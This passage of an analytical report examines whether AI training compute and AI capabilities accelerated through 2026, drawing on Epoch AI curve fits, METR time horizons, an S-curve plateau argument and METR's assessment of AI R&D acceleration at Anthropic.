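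Other companies made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of under 1.6x/year. The training compute of the largest models grew about 5x/year over the same period, but these models were not always the best. A test that selects models by performance would therefore be biased towards finding a slowdown in the growth of the largest runs. Ranking models by compute avoids this bias, but only if compute estimates exist for the largest models.

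OpenAI's extra compute for experiments probably outweighed the reduction in the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and thinks GPT-5 took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. When developers move compute from final runs to experiments, growth slows in a series that counts only final runs, even if their total compute keeps growing.

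Pretraining has probably picked up again since then. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text after pretraining. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, was little better on this measure, and that clear improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Better data and algorithms also improve the measure, so it can't be converted into FLOP. But if pretraining compute followed the same course, a test on OpenAI's flagship models would find an acceleration around GPT-5.3 that was partly a recovery from the earlier pause.

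## What the same tests show for AI capabilities

Tests of this kind do find an acceleration in AI capabilities. Since 2024, the best models' scores on many benchmarks have risen about twice as fast as before. Developers can also improve a model with better algorithms or by having it use more computation on each answer, so the faster gains don't show that growth in training compute accelerated too.

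### Eight curves and four measures

The broadest comparison of curves is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026. It used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150
- the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
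- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code

Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon. On the index scales, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of answering a given question correctly by a fixed factor. A straight line on any of these scales is therefore equivalent to the simple exponential for compute. Epoch AI compared the straight line with seven alternatives, listed here from slowest to fastest implied growth.

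| Curve | Capability score at time t |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with an optional break | a straight line, or one break if BIC prefers it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (T − t) |

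In six-month forecasts of ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line from 2023 did clearly worse than curves that allow faster growth. The reasoning split did best across the three measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started with a jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The result held when Epoch AI used only record-setting models, when it used only the main numbered releases of three developers, and when it filled in a value for every day so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. But the three measures do not confirm the result independently, because they cover many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check the answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch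 AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to find a break. An online post, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, restates the scores as task lengths, using a language model's estimates of how long people would need. It finds one steady exponential from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). That is faster than on METR's own tasks, where the time horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026).

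### Why the faster curves are hard to tell apart

Several of the other faster-than-linear curves forecast almost as well as the reasoning split, and Epoch AI could not estimate the growth rate precisely. One reason is that the forecasts mostly covered short periods. If a quadratic's slope rises from 6 to 14 ECI points a year over three years, then six months after the data end, the quadratic is only 0.3 points above a straight line that continues at 14 points a year. That gap is small compared with the 90% interval for a single leading model's score, which extends about three points either way. After two years the gap would be about five points, but the forecasts for most measures started only in 2024, so there were few long periods to test.

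The choice is easier in hindsight. Epoch AI updated the ECI analysis with data from September 2026 and found growth of 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Its two lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Eighteen of the models set an overall record between March 2023 and June 2026. They typically lie 3.0 points from the best single line, 2.2 from the best quadratic, which is too smooth to reproduce the jump, and 1.0 from a pair of lines split in September 2024.

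The change in slope is less certain, because it depends heavily on GPT-4, which was so far ahead in March 2023 that the record barely rose for a year. There is no good reason to exclude GPT-4, but without it, non-reasoning models improve by 10.8 points a year, and the later rate is only 1.3 times as fast instead of 2.2. The jump is still about five points. In an earlier analysis going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, but cautioned that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

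*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the change at about the same date. Ho and colleagues ran their acceleration detector on real scores and found a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2. The detector often gives false alarms, so this result would be weak on its own, and it isn't independent of the ECI results because both use Epoch AI's benchmark collection.

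The April 2024 date is compatible with a change five months later, in September, when the first reasoning models appeared. A kink fitted to data with a jump tends to fall too early, because the second line has to start climbing before the jump to reach the right height after it. In Epoch AI's September data, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the models that caused the jump.

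Even then, "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of one another. Developers did more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and models produced long chains of reasoning and used more computation to answer each question. The fitted curves cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that the same kind of data fit a coming plateau. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

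h(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−δ(t − t₀)))

In this model, the horizon grows almost exponentially at first, gains the most time per month at the inflection date t₀, and then grows more slowly as it approaches its ceiling γ. The best fit puts the inflection on 6 June 2025 and has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the time horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Measured in minutes, a modest percentage error on a 2025 model is larger than a tenfold error on GPT-2. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and both curves were scored on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

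Later models count against this curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection date, so METR's horizons for o3 (April 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025), 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, imply a ceiling of a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the paper's data, and METR measured its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The uncertainty is large, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that METR considers likely to be noise, so this one result doesn't refute the curve.

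The paper's second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies a base capability by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The base curve reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levels off.

The public ECI record showed no sign of levelling off up to June 2026, and METR's study of Anthropic, which ran until the end of October, found faster progress. Both use measures other than the time horizon, which is becoming less reliable at the task lengths where the forecasts diverge. In the January 2026 version of its test, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

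The argument behind the model holds up better than its dates. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflections can keep growing as one technology after another takes off, but levels off when no new one arrives. A curve fitted to past scores can't show whether another advance as large as reasoning will come.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the cause of a recent acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, and held about 15 interviews.

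Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). More broadly, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It was confident that the speed-up was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It roughly estimated that AI's help with research accounted for 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

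Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check of whether Anthropic's models have started improving faster. The models gained 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. Most of the increase depends on Fable 5. If the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the rate is 16.4 points a year, only 1.3 times as fast as in the first period.

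The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes the same ambiguity in Anthropic's own index. The results for public models alone could be explained by a single step up in capability with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend because they continue along a steeper line. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

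The method also leaves some room for doubt. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic splits its series at a chosen earlier model and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The data suggested the October 2025 date, so METR's interval is too narrow if it treats that date as fixed in advance. METR notes that the index favours tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration. It also gives reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further very recently.

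A larger difficulty is that outsiders can't check the finding about compute. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that the redacted material includes the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw the figures and had no obvious reason to play down compute, so its judgement deserves considerable weight, but the public has to take it on trust.

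It also covers only Anthropic, which was partly catching up. In late September 2025, Anthropic's best public model was three ECI points behind the leader, GPT-5. By June 2026, Anthropic held the record. Closing that gap accounts for about a fifth of its gain over the period. For all developers together, the record among public models fits a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, with no further bend.

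### Capability and compute

Ho and colleagues give a simple equation that shows how capability can accelerate without compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b rises as developers find better algorithms and training methods. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, capability rises by

k × ln g + (annual rise in b)

They estimate k at 0.168 and the annual rise in b at about 0.30 units. With compute growing 4.5x/year, compute adds 0.25 units a year, slightly less than half of the total annual gain. If g stays constant, compute adds the same amount each year, so capability accelerates only if b rises faster.

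If faster compute growth had instead caused the whole break of April 2024, it would have had to add 0.337 units a year. That means multiplying g by e^(0.337/0.168), or 7.4, which would raise growth from 4x to about 30x/year. Ho and colleagues' values of k for three families of Meta's Llama models range from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the required growth between 22x and 66x/year. Training compute for the largest known models grew much more slowly than that.

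Capability scores would also be a poor way to detect a realistic acceleration in compute. If compute growth rose from 4x to 6x a year, the equation implies that scores would rise by only an extra 0.07 units a year, about an eighth of the usual 0.55. A forecaster could easily miss that difference among the effects of changes in algorithms.

The equation is only a rough guide because it assumes that better methods help equally at every scale of compute. Comparisons between individual models support the same point without relying on the equation. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on ECI than GPT-4.5, despite probably using less training compute. OpenAI's models also gained 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its pretraining progress was paused. thezvi attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning.

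One unusually large training run can still make progress appear to accelerate. By the same equation, a run with ten times the compute of the developer's usual trend adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, about eight months of normal progress. Comparing a model from just before that run with one from a year later would give 0.94 units a year instead of 0.55, an apparent speed-up of 1.7 times. The run brings later gains forward, so if the next models return to the old compute trend, their scores will fall back towards the old line. An analyst therefore needs several later models to tell a large run from a lasting change.

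Something like this may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above Anthropic's trend in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, scored close to the trend. Anthropic hasn't published the training compute of either model. The later unreleased models suggest that one large run isn't the whole explanation, but most of the evidence that would settle this is redacted.

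Faster progress in capability could eventually speed up compute growth by bringing in more money. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8x in 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3–4x/year and Anthropic's about 10x/year, so combined growth sped up even though neither company was growing faster than before. Combined revenue will keep growing at the higher rate only if Anthropic can maintain its pace now that it is much larger.
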